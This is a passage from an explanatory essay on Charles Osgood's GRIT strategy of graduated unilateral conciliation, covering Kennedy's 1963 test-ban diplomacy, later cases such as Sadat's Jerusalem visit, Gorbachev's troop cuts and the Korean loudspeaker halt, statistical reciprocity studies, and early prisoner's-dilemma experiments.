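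The allies had some reason to worry about who would gain from the thaw. Time's *Cold War* reported that summer that the Moscow talks had upset the West German government, which feared that a test ban combined with a non-aggression formula would raise East Germany's standing and erode the hope of reunification. Kennedy repeated the American pledge on reunification and pointed out that states which do not recognize each other still sign the same treaties. Radio Moscow, a propaganda station with an interest in showing NATO divided, reported that at a NATO meeting in late August, France, West Germany, Greece and Turkey had opposed a non-aggression pact while seven members, including the United States and Britain, favoured one. Bloomfield and colleagues think Khrushchev aimed both to divide the alliance and to stop a planned nuclear force that NATO members would share.

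Etzioni attributes most of the slowdown to the West, but the Soviet government was also becoming less conciliatory. On 21 October the Soviet news agency TASS issued its first serious warning to the West since the test ban, about the shared NATO force. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the outcome of the agreement on orbital weapons may have contributed. The Soviet government had told its citizens on 10 October that there was an "agreement in principle", but a week later it had to describe it as only an expression of intention, because the United States was not ready to press for a treaty. Bloomfield and colleagues speculate that this hardened opposition within the Soviet leadership to further understandings.

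Kennedy's assassination on 22 November makes the question harder to settle, since nobody can know whether he would have resumed his initiatives after the election. In his earlier piece for the Belfer Center, Bunn objects that Etzioni missed the initiatives that continued under Lyndon Johnson. If those count, the process slowed in October but lasted until at least April 1964. Even so, at Geneva early in 1964 the Soviet delegation rejected American proposals to freeze missile and bomber numbers and to reduce bomber forces, and on 1 March Gromyko publicly blamed the West for the lack of progress.

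### Was Kennedy following Osgood?

Bidgood notes that the guide to Kennedy's papers lists *An Alternative to War or Surrender* in two places, and that one of the copies came from a member of the public in Michigan. Presidents receive many books, so the listings do not show that Kennedy read it. Bunn wrote in 2013 that Kennedy was familiar with the book, but gave no evidence there. Osgood joined the arms control agency's advisory board only in 1964, so he could not have influenced the speech through that role.

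McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, is the most important witness. The Clinton St. Quarterly reports that he had not heard of GRIT until shortly before its 1987 article, and that he said Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. This account is second-hand and dates from more than twenty years after the event, and Bundy may not have known everything the president and his speechwriters had read. Still, he would very probably have known about a planned series of concessions to the Soviet Union, since the State and Defense Departments would have had to agree to it. Kennedy most likely took a single step, or at most borrowed an idea that was in circulation, and had no programme of the kind Osgood described.

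A government can follow GRIT without knowing the name, so its moves matter more, and some of the moves in 1963 fit the strategy well. Kennedy announced a change of policy before acting on it. He then halted atmospheric nuclear tests, which other countries could verify because the explosions are hard to hide. The halt left the American deterrent intact. The exchanges then spread to several fields, including weapons and wheat.

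Other features of Kennedy's approach do not fit GRIT. Osgood wanted the initiator to invite a response without naming one, but Kennedy made his halt to atmospheric nuclear tests conditional on other countries doing exactly the same. This makes it resemble the opening move of a tit-for-tat player. The condition was mild, because the Soviet Union could meet it by not testing, and a formal demand would probably have been received worse.

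Kennedy did not follow his halt to atmospheric nuclear tests with a bigger unilateral step, even after Khrushchev praised him and reportedly stopped producing bombers. His main contributions after the test halt were a treaty, talks on a Soviet proposal and the sale of grain, which also suited American farmers. Meanwhile, the United States continued its underground tests and its plan for a NATO nuclear force, although Osgood had warned against mixing conciliation with acts that looked threatening.

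Khrushchev answered Kennedy's speech within five days, and he had some warning, because Kennedy's team had consulted the Soviet government informally beforehand. Kennedy therefore never had to follow Osgood's rule about persisting without a reply, which is the most distinctive and riskiest part of GRIT. The two leaders tried something closer to the strategy's opening stage.

### Khrushchev's other reasons

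The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun negotiating a test ban in 1958, and they had already come close to agreement over the winter of 1962–63. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, to check whether a suspicious tremor had been an underground explosion. He said he was offering this chiefly to help the president win support at home. Kennedy thanked him and asked for eight to ten. The Soviet side broke off talks in New York on 31 January, after three weeks without agreement on the number. The West came down to seven on 1 April, but by the end of that month the Soviet negotiator was calling the debate "a sheer waste of time".

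The two sides kept talking in private. Scientists from the three countries met in London in March, evidently with their governments' approval, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, sent Khrushchev personal messages on 24 April and 31 May. His second reply allowed Kennedy to announce the Moscow conference. The Soviet decision to hold serious talks therefore came before the speech and cannot have been a response to it. The treaty avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out the underground tests that had caused it.

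Khrushchev's December letter also offered a concession meant to help the other side, but it failed. The offer was private and depended on the two sides reaching a deal, so Kennedy could treat it as an opening bid. Kennedy's halt took effect at once without a signed agreement, so there was nothing to negotiate. This contrast gives Osgood's reasoning some support, though not much, because the halt was also a far smaller step for anyone to accept than foreign inspectors on Soviet soil would have been.

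The Cuban crisis is the most familiar rival explanation. Khrushchev spoke afterwards of its sobering effect on American leaders and distinguished "sober" people in Washington from "madmen". He had therefore begun to revise his picture of the enemy six months before Kennedy asked Americans to do the same. But the crisis does not explain everything. Clemens and Griffiths find no immediate or dramatic shift in Soviet positions after it, and the Soviet government had already moved towards a partial test ban in August 1962, before the crisis.

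Bloomfield and colleagues argue that by mid-1962 the Soviet leaders faced lasting inferiority in nuclear forces and a slowing economy. They could enter an expensive arms race, seek an understanding with the United States, or gain strength quickly by moving existing missiles closer to American territory. In their account, Khrushchev tried moving missiles to Cuba, and when that failed he sought an understanding. A test ban appealed to him because it would slow American advances, especially in the reliability of missiles and their ability to get through defences, at a time when he believed he had the lead in very large warheads.

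The Soviet economy also gave Khrushchev a reason to reduce tension. Estimated Soviet military spending was about 40% higher in 1962 than in 1957. By one Western index, civilian industry grew 10.7% a year between 1954 and 1957 but only 6.7% a year between 1959 and 1962. After a disastrous harvest in 1963, Khrushchev had to buy a huge quantity of wheat from the United States. In April 1964 he complained that rockets and cannons were "not meat, not milk, not butter, not bread".

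China gave Khrushchev reasons both to seek better relations with the United States and to avoid them. As his quarrel with China worsened, he had more reason to secure his western side, and Soviet and Chinese delegations were meeting in Moscow at the same time as the test ban negotiators. But every friendly word to Washington let the Chinese leaders accuse him of betrayal again. When Soviet leaders asked in July whether the Chinese really believed that all bourgeois governments lacked reason, they answered in print that there is "no reason that can transcend class".

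Politics inside the Kremlin also mattered. Frol Kozlov, a powerful party secretary who seems to have favoured heavy industry over consumer goods, had a stroke in April 1963. Bloomfield and colleagues think his absence may have helped Khrushchev to move on the test ban. They rank changes in the balance of opinion among Soviet leaders as the most important influence on policy between 1962 and 1964, followed by strategic inferiority and, only slightly behind it, the economy. The opportunities and limits that the West presented, which would include a conciliatory American speech, come fourth, and China comes last.

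Bloomfield and colleagues ranked the factors by informed judgement. They worked from speeches, newspapers and broadcasts, could not interview any Soviet participant, and say they cannot give the factors exact weights. Several of their inferences, including the one about Kozlov, depend on who appeared in public and when. But they were specialists in Soviet policy, they wrote within two years of the events, and they had no theory of tension reduction to defend.

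A supporter of GRIT could accept nearly all of this. Weakness, obligations to consumers and fear of China would explain why Khrushchev wanted a thaw, but two governments can both want one and still be afraid to go first. The speech might have prompted them to start. That argument depends on timing, because missile inferiority and poor growth had been present for years and could not by themselves explain why June 1963 was different from May.

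### When the Soviet tone changed

Clemens and Griffiths tracked the tone of Soviet broadcasts and articles on disarmament month by month. The phases they identified appear here beside what the two governments were doing in private.

| Period | Soviet propaganda | Dealings with Washington |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 to February 1963 | Agreement is within reach, but Kennedy faces strong pressure at home | Khrushchev offers inspections, and the talks fail |
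| March to May 1963 | Hostile: the West is stalling and arming | Agreements on satellites and atomic energy; hotline accepted; letters prepare the Moscow talks |
| June to mid-October 1963 | Restrained, with blame placed on "militarist" opponents of agreement | Hotline and test ban signed; understanding on orbital weapons |
| From 21 October 1963 to April 1964 | Harder again, with attacks on the shared NATO force | Military budget cut; pledges on fissile material |

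Soviet statements did begin to soften in June. After Khrushchev praised the speech and then proposed a partial ban, they played down American aggressiveness and described Western governments as under pressure from their own hardliners. This is the study's best evidence that the speech made a difference, and it is what a believer in GRIT would predict.

But the speech also announced the Moscow talks. If the Soviet government had already decided to sign a treaty, it would have wanted to soften its propaganda that summer, whatever it thought of Kennedy's words, to avoid giving the treaty's American opponents quotations to use. Clemens and Griffiths believe Khrushchev had probably chosen a test ban before 2 July, though they cannot say how long before.

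In the spring of 1963, the Soviet Union's public tone was a poor guide to its policy. Its propaganda was at its most hostile that year while private dealings were going well, and it had been hopeful the previous winter while the talks broke down. Clemens and Griffiths suspect that the harsh language partly protected Khrushchev from communists at home and abroad who saw any agreement with the West as surrender. They advise that a Soviet government seeking an arms agreement may prefer to negotiate privately and keep up a fairly hard line in public.

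This complicates Osgood's plan to have world opinion press the opponent to respond. An opponent whose own hardliners are watching may find a public response the hardest kind to give, and may reply quietly, in a way the initiator's public never sees. If the initiating government then judged the response by its opponent's newspapers, it could conclude that its concession had failed and stop too early. In 1963 the private channels were good enough to prevent this mistake.

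### What one case can show

The thaw shows that a government could publicly stop a military activity without first getting a signed agreement and not be exploited for it, even by an adversary that had deceived it about missiles less than a year before. Moscow did not read this step as weakness, although some had held that it would read any unilateral step that way. The stakes were small, though, and the stronger country moved first. A weaker government might have drawn a different response.

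It is impossible to be sure that the speech caused the treaty, because we cannot observe what would have happened without it. The Moscow talks would have opened on 15 July anyway, and Khrushchev had pressing reasons to want a result. The talks might have produced the same treaty, or Khrushchev might have used the non-aggression pact as a pretext for breaking them off. Kennedy's tone may have made it easier for Khrushchev to let the pact go, but Khrushchev's own interests would also explain why he did.

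The speech could have helped the treaty even if it changed no minds in Moscow. Bostdorff and Ferris, in *John F. Kennedy at American University*, argue that Kennedy gradually led his listeners to accept a world in which a test ban treaty with the Soviet Union was possible. American treaties need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which approved this one in September by 80 votes to 19. Khrushchev had made his December offer with American domestic politics in mind, so he clearly understood that it was pointless to make concessions to a president who could not win the Senate's approval.

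Writers looking for examples of GRIT naturally pick an episode in which a conciliatory speech preceded an agreement, and they have less reason to remember gestures that got no answer, such as those Osgood complained of in 1961. Without counting those, nobody can say how often a speech like Kennedy's gets a reply like Khrushchev's.

The most direct evidence would be records of what the Soviet leaders said to one another between the message of 31 May and Khrushchev's speech of 2 July. Without them, the closest thing to testimony is a remark Khrushchev made in April 1964, which Bloomfield and colleagues quote. He said he had been criticized for praising Kennedy's speech, and defended the praise by saying that a communist should not assume all his opponents were fools. He had no need to bring it up, since Kennedy had been dead for months and the praise was by then losing him support among other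 communists. His colleagues removed him from office that October, and his dealings with the West were probably among their complaints.

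## Has it worked in other conflicts between states?

Governments have made many other conciliatory moves without first getting an agreement. The table lists seven of them, with what came back each time.

| First move | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union gives way on Austria, February 1955 | Treaty in May, summit in July | Occupation of Austria ends |
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, March 1958 | American and British halt from 31 October | Lasts nearly three years, then collapses |
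| Egypt's president visits Jerusalem, November 1977 | Talks, which stall and resume | Peace treaty, March 1979 |
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, August 1985 | None | Soviet Union resumes in February 1987 |
| Soviet troop cut, December 1988 | American proposal for joint cuts, May 1989 | Treaty on conventional forces, November 1990 |
| American nuclear withdrawals, September 1991 | Soviet withdrawals eight days later | Thousands of warheads leave service |
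| South Korea silences its border loudspeakers, June 2025 | North Korea does the same within a day | No talks; both still silent in early November 2026 |

### Three Soviet halts to nuclear testing

The Soviet Union unilaterally halted nuclear testing in 1958, 1985 and 1991, so these halts are the nearest thing to a repeated experiment on GRIT. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA, traces the 1958 halt through US government records.

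On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. President Eisenhower complained to Khrushchev that the promise came in bold headlines while the exception, that Soviet tests might resume if the Americans went ahead, came in small type. He went ahead with the American series and added more tests to it, since he was already considering a pause afterwards. His advisers disagreed about who would gain from a pause. The Defense Department expected a military loss, while his science adviser, James Killian, thought a halt would help the side that was ahead. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had argued that the United States needed "concrete actions" to correct its image abroad as a militaristic nation. Osgood later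 counted on this pressure from world opinion.

In August 1958 Eisenhower announced that the United States would halt nuclear testing from 31 October. Both governments then tested as fast as they could. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the pause had begun. Eisenhower did not resume testing in response to the last two. A strict tit-for-tat player would have done so, and the pause might have ended within its first week.

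The American commitment not to test nuclear weapons expired at the end of 1959, but Eisenhower said that the United States would continue to hold off, though it was free to resume. The Soviet government had already promised not to test as long as the West did not. For the next 20 months, the halt therefore depended only on each side's restraint.

Doubt about cheating undermined the moratorium on nuclear tests. The American tests of October 1958 suggested that underground explosions of up to about 20 kilotons (the force of 20,000 tons of TNT) could escape detection, where scientists had earlier put the limit at 5. The United States then wanted far more inspection on Soviet soil than the Soviet government would accept. As early as February 1959 a senior State Department official, Douglas Dillon, told a White House meeting that the Americans no longer expected an acceptable treaty and now mainly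 wanted to avoid the blame. In April 1961 the American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, but officials still worried that it would. After a hostile meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna that June, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question was how to end the talks so that the Soviets seemed responsible. Khrushchev acted first, announcing on 30 August that Soviet tests would resume.

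The Soviet government tried another initiative during the halt, announcing a cut in its armed forces in January 1960, but the West did not match it. Otherwise the two governments relied on reaching a treaty, and when that became unlikely they had no smaller exchange to fall back on. Osgood's advice to keep making concessions in different areas might have helped if both had followed it, although it is hard to see what concession in 1961 would have outweighed the Soviet threat to West Berlin.

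Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, stopped nuclear testing again on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He extended the halt several times while the United States carried out about twenty tests. In 1986 his government let a private group of American scientists set up seismometers near its main test site. He resumed testing in February 1987. Few leaders have followed Osgood's rule about persisting without a reply more closely, but the United States did not stop testing during those eighteen months.

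President Reagan's administration did not want to stop testing, since it was developing new weapons and doubted that anyone could verify a ban. When a side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, game theorists call the situation deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance cannot resolve deadlock, because fear is not the obstacle. The political scientist Alexander George also objected in 1988 that the moratorium was too conditional to count as GRIT, since Gorbachev kept asking the Americans to join it.

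Gorbachev announced a third halt to nuclear testing, for one year, on 5 October 1991. The United States went on testing until September 1992, when Congress imposed a nine-month pause that President George H. W. Bush accepted reluctantly. The Soviet gesture was much the same as in 1985, but by the time Congress acted, the Soviet Union had ceased to exist and many members saw little reason to keep testing. The change in what Americans wanted probably mattered more than anything Gorbachev did.

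### Concessions too large to dismiss

A state gives up little by stopping tests at a convenient moment. In a second group of cases, the state that moved first gave up something an insincere government would have wanted to keep.

The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France had occupied Austria since 1945, and years of talks had not produced a treaty to end the occupation. Stalin died in March 1953. The next month Eisenhower publicly called for deeds that would prove Soviet good faith, including an Austrian treaty. In February 1955 the Soviet government dropped its demand that a withdrawal wait for a settlement over Germany. The four powers signed the treaty on 15 May, and Soviet troops left that autumn.

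In a 1987 article, the political scientist Deborah Larson read the Soviet concession on Austria as a case of GRIT. She argued that it and a string of smaller concessions since 1953 persuaded a distrustful American government to hold the summit that Moscow wanted. Her reading is plausible, but the Soviet Union also had a strategic reason. West Germany was about to join NATO, and a neutral Austria would at least stay out of it. Eisenhower had also said beforehand what he would accept as proof, so the Soviet leaders did not have to guess. Osgood's rules leave out this step, but an adversary that wants reassurance can make the first move easier by saying what would provide it.

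The goodwill did not last long after the summit opened at Geneva in July. Eisenhower proposed there that each country let the other's aircraft photograph its territory, and the Soviet government rejected the plan within two weeks. He had offered an exchange and had not opened American skies unilaterally, so this was more a failed bargain than a failed unilateral initiative.

Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem broke Osgood's rules more openly, because Osgood had warned against large, sudden openings. Egypt and Israel had fought four wars since 1948, and no Arab leader had ever publicly visited Israel. On 9 November 1977 Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that he was willing to go to the Israeli parliament, and ten days later he was in Jerusalem.

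Sadat's visit was a large concession politically but a small one militarily. He moved no troops and gave up no land, so Egypt's defences were unchanged, but he publicly recognised a state that Egypt had refused to recognise. He could not take this back. The Arab League suspended Egypt in 1979, and Islamist soldiers murdered Sadat in 1981. An insincere leader would have been unlikely to accept such risks, so the visit was a strong signal that he was sincere.

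Israel was slow to reciprocate Sadat's visit. Its prime minister, Menachem Begin, went to Egypt in December with proposals that disappointed Sadat, and by January 1978 the talks had stalled. President Jimmy Carter revived them that September with thirteen days of mediation at Camp David. Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979 and completed its withdrawal from the Sinai peninsula in 1982. The visit also followed limited withdrawal agreements between the two countries in 1974 and 1975 and a secret meeting of their envoys in Morocco two months before Sadat travelled, so he had good reason to expect a welcome, much as Kennedy did in 1963.

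Gorbachev told the United Nations on 7 December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever other countries did. The cuts included 10,000 tanks in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. In the theory's terms, this was a better signal than the test moratorium, because a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would have needed tanks most and Western governments could count them leaving. It also got a better response. After a long policy review, the new Bush administration proposed in May 1989 that each superpower keep no more than 275,000 troops in Europe, and a treaty limiting conventional forces followed in November 1990. Gorbachev badly needed to save money, so he might have made the cuts without any hope of a response. The cuts probably also encouraged Eastern Europeans to think that Soviet troops would no longer rescue their governments,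 a risk that Osgood's rules on military security do not cover.

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for it. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with matching cuts in nuclear artillery, missile warheads and naval weapons. He took 503 intercontinental missiles off alert and promised to reduce strategic warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 allowed by the treaty signed that summer. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, added further cuts in January 1992.

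This exchange resembles Osgood's arms race in reverse more closely than any other, and it moved faster than any negotiation could have. But Bush was giving up weapons that had lost most of their purpose when the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe dissolved. Both governments also feared that Soviet warheads would fall into the wrong hands as the country came apart, so they already shared a goal and needed to act quickly. Moving this fast left neither side with any right to inspect the other, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished what Yeltsin promised.

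### Loudspeakers on the Korean border

South Korea's recent policy, which included halting its loudspeaker broadcasts to the North in 2025, is closer to the small beginnings that Osgood recommended. The two Koreas have broadcast propaganda across their border, on and off, since 1963. They agreed to stop in 2004 and again in 2018. In 2015 the South restarted its broadcasts after a North Korean mine injured its soldiers, and the two armies exchanged artillery fire. It restarted them again in June 2024 because the North was sending over balloons carrying rubbish, about 7,000 of them between May and November, according to Michigan Public's *South Korea halts propaganda broadcasts along border with rival North* (2025). The North, whose own loudspeakers played howling animals and gongs, said it sent the balloons in response to leaflets from South Korean activists.

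Lee Jae Myung became South Korea's president in June 2025 after promising in his campaign to stop the loudspeaker broadcasts. On 9 June a military spokesman said a complete stop would still depend on what the North did. Two days later the government switched the loudspeakers off without waiting, which a presidential spokesperson called a "proactive step". RFA's *North Korea halts loudspeaker border broadcasts day after South Korea’s suspension* (2025) reported that the North's noise stopped at midnight. The South did not quite move first, though, because the North had sent no balloons since late 2024, which the South's military gave as one reason for the halt.

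Lee went further in early August, when the army dismantled about 20 fixed loudspeakers. It kept more than ten portable ones, so the step was easy to reverse. On 1 September the defence ministry announced that it had suspended a military radio programme aimed at the North (Vaid, 2025, *South Korea halts anti-North radio broadcasts*). In a speech reported by the Daily Sabah, Lee also promised "proactive, gradual steps" to restore a 2018 agreement on buffer zones and no-fly zones, wording that resembles Osgood's.

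North Korea's response was confusing. The South's military said in August that the North was also taking down some of its loudspeakers, and Lee welcomed this as a "reciprocal measure". Press photographers on the southern side could still see speakers, according to The Republic's *Powerful sister of North Korean leader denies removal of front-line speakers*. The North Korean leader's sister, Kim Yo Jong, then said that the North had "never removed loudspeakers". Seoul stood by its assessment, according to Tamsut's *North Korea denies removing propaganda loudspeakers* (2025). Either the South was mistaken, or the North reciprocated but did not want to acknowledge it. The Soviet government had been similarly quiet about some of its restraint in 1963. Lee's public welcome may have made any quiet reciprocation harder to continue, because it portrayed the North as responding to Seoul while the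 North insisted that it did not want better relations.

The policy's hardest test came in 2026. North Korean troops had been fortifying the border since April 2024 and had repeatedly crossed the Military Demarcation Line, which divides the two countries, while they worked. Southern troops drove them back with warning broadcasts and warning shots. On 21 September a mine injured three South Korean soldiers on their own side of the line. An interim military inquiry thought it very likely that the mine was North Korean, and the US-led United Nations Command called the blast a violation of the armistice. The North denied responsibility. According to Bahk (2026), in *DMZ mine blast puts Seoul's NK outreach at risk*, an official of the South's Joint Chiefs of Staff found it hard to conclude that anyone had targeted the soldiers, because southern troops had rarely entered the area for decades. The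 blast may have been an instance of noise, and the two sides could not agree on what had happened.

Some experts urged the government to switch the loudspeakers back on, as it had done in 2015, but it did not. On 1 October Lee said he would keep taking practical steps to reduce tension (Yi 2026, *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute*). On 19 October Kim Yo Jong complained of 2,870 southern loudspeaker broadcasts and 201 warning shots since the start of August (The Korea Times 2026, *NK leader's sister calls situation at southern border 'very unstable'*). She was presumably counting the warnings to soldiers at the line, which the South regards as defensive and distinct from propaganda. Two days later she announced that the North's loudspeakers would be operating along the whole border before the end of October. Seoul promised a "proportionate measure" if that happened but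 said it had decided nothing (Park 2026, *Seoul mulls 'proportionate measure' over Pyongyang's loudspeaker threat*).

Kim Yo-jong softened her threat within a day, saying that the loudspeakers would go on standby. The South's military could not confirm any broadcasts by the end of October. The SBS journalist Kim (2026), in *Kim Yo-jong Warned of Resuming Loudspeakers in October*, mentions analysis that the North did not want more tension while it was building its fortifications. On 4 November, observers could see northern loudspeakers from two places in the South but heard nothing from them (Betts and O'Carroll, 2026, *North Korean loudspeakers visible at border, but no broadcasts heard*).

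The mutual silence had then lasted almost seventeen months, continuing even after a mine blast of the kind that led to artillery fire in 2015. That was a real result, and the South's refusal to retaliate at once probably helped. But the exchange never grew. The North took back none of its hostile declarations and did not return to talks, so under Osgood's third rule Lee had no grounds for a much larger step. The North had also wanted the southern broadcasts stopped because it tries hard to keep South Korean music and news from its soldiers. In return, it stopped only its own broadcasts of noises such as gongs and howling wolves.

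### Why some replies came and others did not

The size of the concession does not separate the successes from the failures, because even a large one persuades only if the other side can see that it reduces a threat. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 1.2 million, more than twice the cut Gorbachev announced in 1988. He presented it alongside boasts about Soviet missiles, so Western governments could take it for a modernisation of his forces. The West made no comparable cut, and Khrushchev suspended the reduction in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis.

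A new leader does not guarantee a reply either. New leaders made the first move in the Austrian, 1980s and South Korean cases, perhaps because they had no past policy to defend, but the Americans ignored Gorbachev's moratorium even though he was new.

McDonnell compares three episodes of nuclear diplomacy, choosing failures as well as successes, and finds that cooperation lasts when neither side expects it to shift the balance of power, when leaders care about the long term, and when cheating is hard to hide. The 1958 halt met all these conditions at first but no longer did by 1961. They explain the 1991 withdrawals less well, which happened without verification when the two sides feared loose warheads more than each other.

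The clearest difference between these cases is what the other side wanted before the first concession. Begin wanted Arab recognition, Eisenhower had asked for the Austrian treaty, and both governments in 1991 wanted short-range warheads under control. In each case the initiative removed a doubt about whether the other side would go along. Reagan did not want a test ban, so there was no such doubt for Gorbachev's moratorium to remove. Korea lies in between. Both governments wanted quiet on the border but only one wanted a wider thaw, and their exchange of concessions did not go beyond quieting the border.

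This explanation is easy to abuse because, once the outcome is known, anyone can claim that the other side did or did not want it. Preferences can be hard to judge beforehand, as in 1977, when many Israelis doubted that Egypt wanted peace. The explanation is useful for forecasting only when the other side has already shown its preferences, as Eisenhower did in 1953 and the Reagan administration did by rejecting a test ban.

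### Counting the gestures that nobody remembers

As with the thaw of 1963, the famous cases here make GRIT look more effective than it is, because writers remember the gestures that were reciprocated. Textbooks cover Sadat's journey because it led to a treaty, while few people outside the field have heard of Khrushchev's troop cut.

One remedy is to list all the public acts of one government towards another, including gestures that went unanswered. Researchers score each act on a scale from very hostile to very cooperative and add up the scores for each month. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman used such data on the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 onwards. They applied vector autoregression, a method that predicts each country's behaviour from its own past behaviour and that of the others. They could then use the estimated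 equations to simulate a sudden friendly gesture by one country and trace the responses among all three.

Goldstein and Freeman found that the United States, the Soviet Union and China tended to answer cooperation with cooperation. Their 1991 paper, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, describes the behaviour of all three as a fairly stable mixture of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine, meaning that governments also go on doing what they did last month. Routine weakens the effect of a single gesture but helps a patient policy, because a habit of cooperation would persist too. In the simulations of the 1990 book, the best strategy was a progressive form of GRIT, in which one side steadily raises its level of cooperation. This result is nearly built into the simulations. If the equations have each side return a fixed share of what it receives, the side that keeps giving more will keep getting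 more, and the simulated opponent will never start to exploit the concessions.

Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, analysed 504 months of American and Soviet behaviour, from 1948 to 1989. In their main model, a rise of 10 points in the American score went with a rise of about 2.4 points in the Soviet score in the same month. If the Americans had responded to the Soviet rise in the same proportion, their own score would have risen by about 0.6 points, and the exchange would have died out almost at once. On these figures, one friendly act does not start a lasting exchange, and a government has to keep making new ones, as Osgood said.

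The link also varied considerably when Schneider and colleagues estimated it separately for each American president. The t-ratio measures how clearly an estimate stands out from chance, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 or more.

| President | Soviet change per point of American change, same month | t-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Truman | 0.56 | 8.57 |
| Eisenhower | 0.25 | 4.10 |
| Kennedy | 0.39 | 1.86 |
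| Johnson | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Nixon | 0.19 | 4.68 |
| Ford | 0.19 | 2.89 |
| Carter | 0.11 | 1.58 |
| Reagan | 0.46 | 5.10 |

Under Johnson the Soviet Union hardly responded to American behaviour, and under Carter the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. The estimate for Kennedy, the president in the best-known case of GRIT, rests on only 35 months and is uncertain. Schneider and colleagues also cite work by McGinnis and Williams, who found that sudden one-sided changes of policy, such as a surprise concession, usually had little effect on the rivalry between 1948 and 1978. Same-month figures also cannot show which side was responding to the other, because an event such as a summit raises both scores at once.

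The same study examined a dispute over Gorbachev's policy, which Goldstein and Freeman had called a "super-version" of GRIT. Schneider and colleagues tested whether Soviet cooperation rose because he took power, because of his unilateral initiatives, or because of American pressure. They found an abrupt and lasting rise when he took office in March 1985. Accounting for the months in which he announced initiatives explained nothing further. American pressure was also a poor explanation, since American behaviour had already hardened in the later Carter years and showed no distinct break when Reagan came in. However, a rise starting in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took office, fits almost as well, so the model does not tie the rise closely to the change of leader.

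Their test of the initiatives is weaker than it sounds. They measured whether Gorbachev's initiatives changed Soviet behaviour towards the United States, but GRIT is supposed to change the other side's behaviour, and this part of the study did not examine the American response. They also treated each initiative as an event lasting one month, although Osgood expected effects to build up slowly. They acknowledge that their data may give too little weight to tacit bargaining, and that the statistics cannot show whether Soviet leaders had a long-term plan or were "muddling through". The historical evidence they cite favours muddling through, with an arms policy that emerged piecemeal. Gorbachev probably had a direction but no schedule, and a government negotiating with him would have had trouble telling this from a long-term plan.

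There is also evidence from the Middle East, outside the Cold War rivalry. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, used computers to code news reports about 12 pairs of states and other parties, and analysed 1979–90 and 1991–95 separately. In both periods, nearly every pair in sustained conflict responded in kind to each other's actions, as did most of the other pairs. Only a few responded to US actions, though these included Iraq and the Israelis and Palestinians. Reciprocity did not predict which pairs would become friendlier over the long run. The pairs that did become friendlier reciprocated, responded to the United States, or both, but many pairs that behaved in these ways stayed hostile.

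The result fits the way two tit-for-tat players echo each other's moves. Enemies who answer each other in kind will return a raid as reliably as a concession.

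## What happened when the strategy was tested in the laboratory?

Laboratory experiments can compare how people play the same game with and without a conciliatory opponent, a comparison historians cannot make for a single event such as Kennedy's speech in the summer of 1963. American researchers ran many such experiments from the 1960s to the early 1990s, using versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Usually a volunteer sat alone in a booth and played for points or pennies against an opponent said to be in another booth. Often there was no other player, and the experimenter took the moves from a fixed plan, called a programmed strategy, so that everyone in one group faced the same opponent. If one group then cooperated more than another, the opponent's behaviour was the likely reason.

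### Disarming with poker chips

In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues first had pairs of real players play a game in which they could disarm by degrees. Each of the 128 male students had a board with 20 poker chips, white side up. In each game he turned any number of them over to blue, without seeing his partner's choice. For half the pairs, the white sides represented missiles and the blue sides factories.

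If student A turned *a* chips and student B turned *b*, A received 2*b* − *a* units and B received 2*a* − *b*. Each chip a student turned lost him 1 unit and gained his partner 2. Two students who turned all their chips got 20 units each, and two who turned none got nothing. A student who disarmed completely while his partner kept every missile lost 20 units and gave the partner 40. Each chip was a small prisoner's dilemma, and a student could choose how many to turn. A unit was worth a fifth of a cent, so a loss of 20 units came to only four cents.

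Each pair played 55 games, and the researchers classified the pairs by how they played the last five. In 26 of the 64 pairs, called Doves, both students were turning nearly all their chips. In 17 pairs, called Hawks, both turned almost none. The other 21 pairs, called Mugwumps, had settled on neither pattern.

Personality questionnaires were almost no help in predicting which pairs would cooperate. One student, an active campaigner for disarmament, repeatedly betrayed his partner and rearmed because he could not resist the chance of a big win. The only trait that seemed to matter was tolerance for ambiguity, and only when both partners had it.

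The opening moves were a better guide to which type a pair would become. Over the first five games, future Doves turned an average of 8.5 chips a game, future Hawks 4.8 and future Mugwumps 4.2. In 14 pairs, one student turned more than half his chips over those games and his partner did not. Ten of these pairs became Doves, compared with 16 of the other 50. One-sided generosity at the start often went with cooperation later. But the students chose whether to be generous, so the generous ones may have differed in other ways, such as how readily they forgave a partner.

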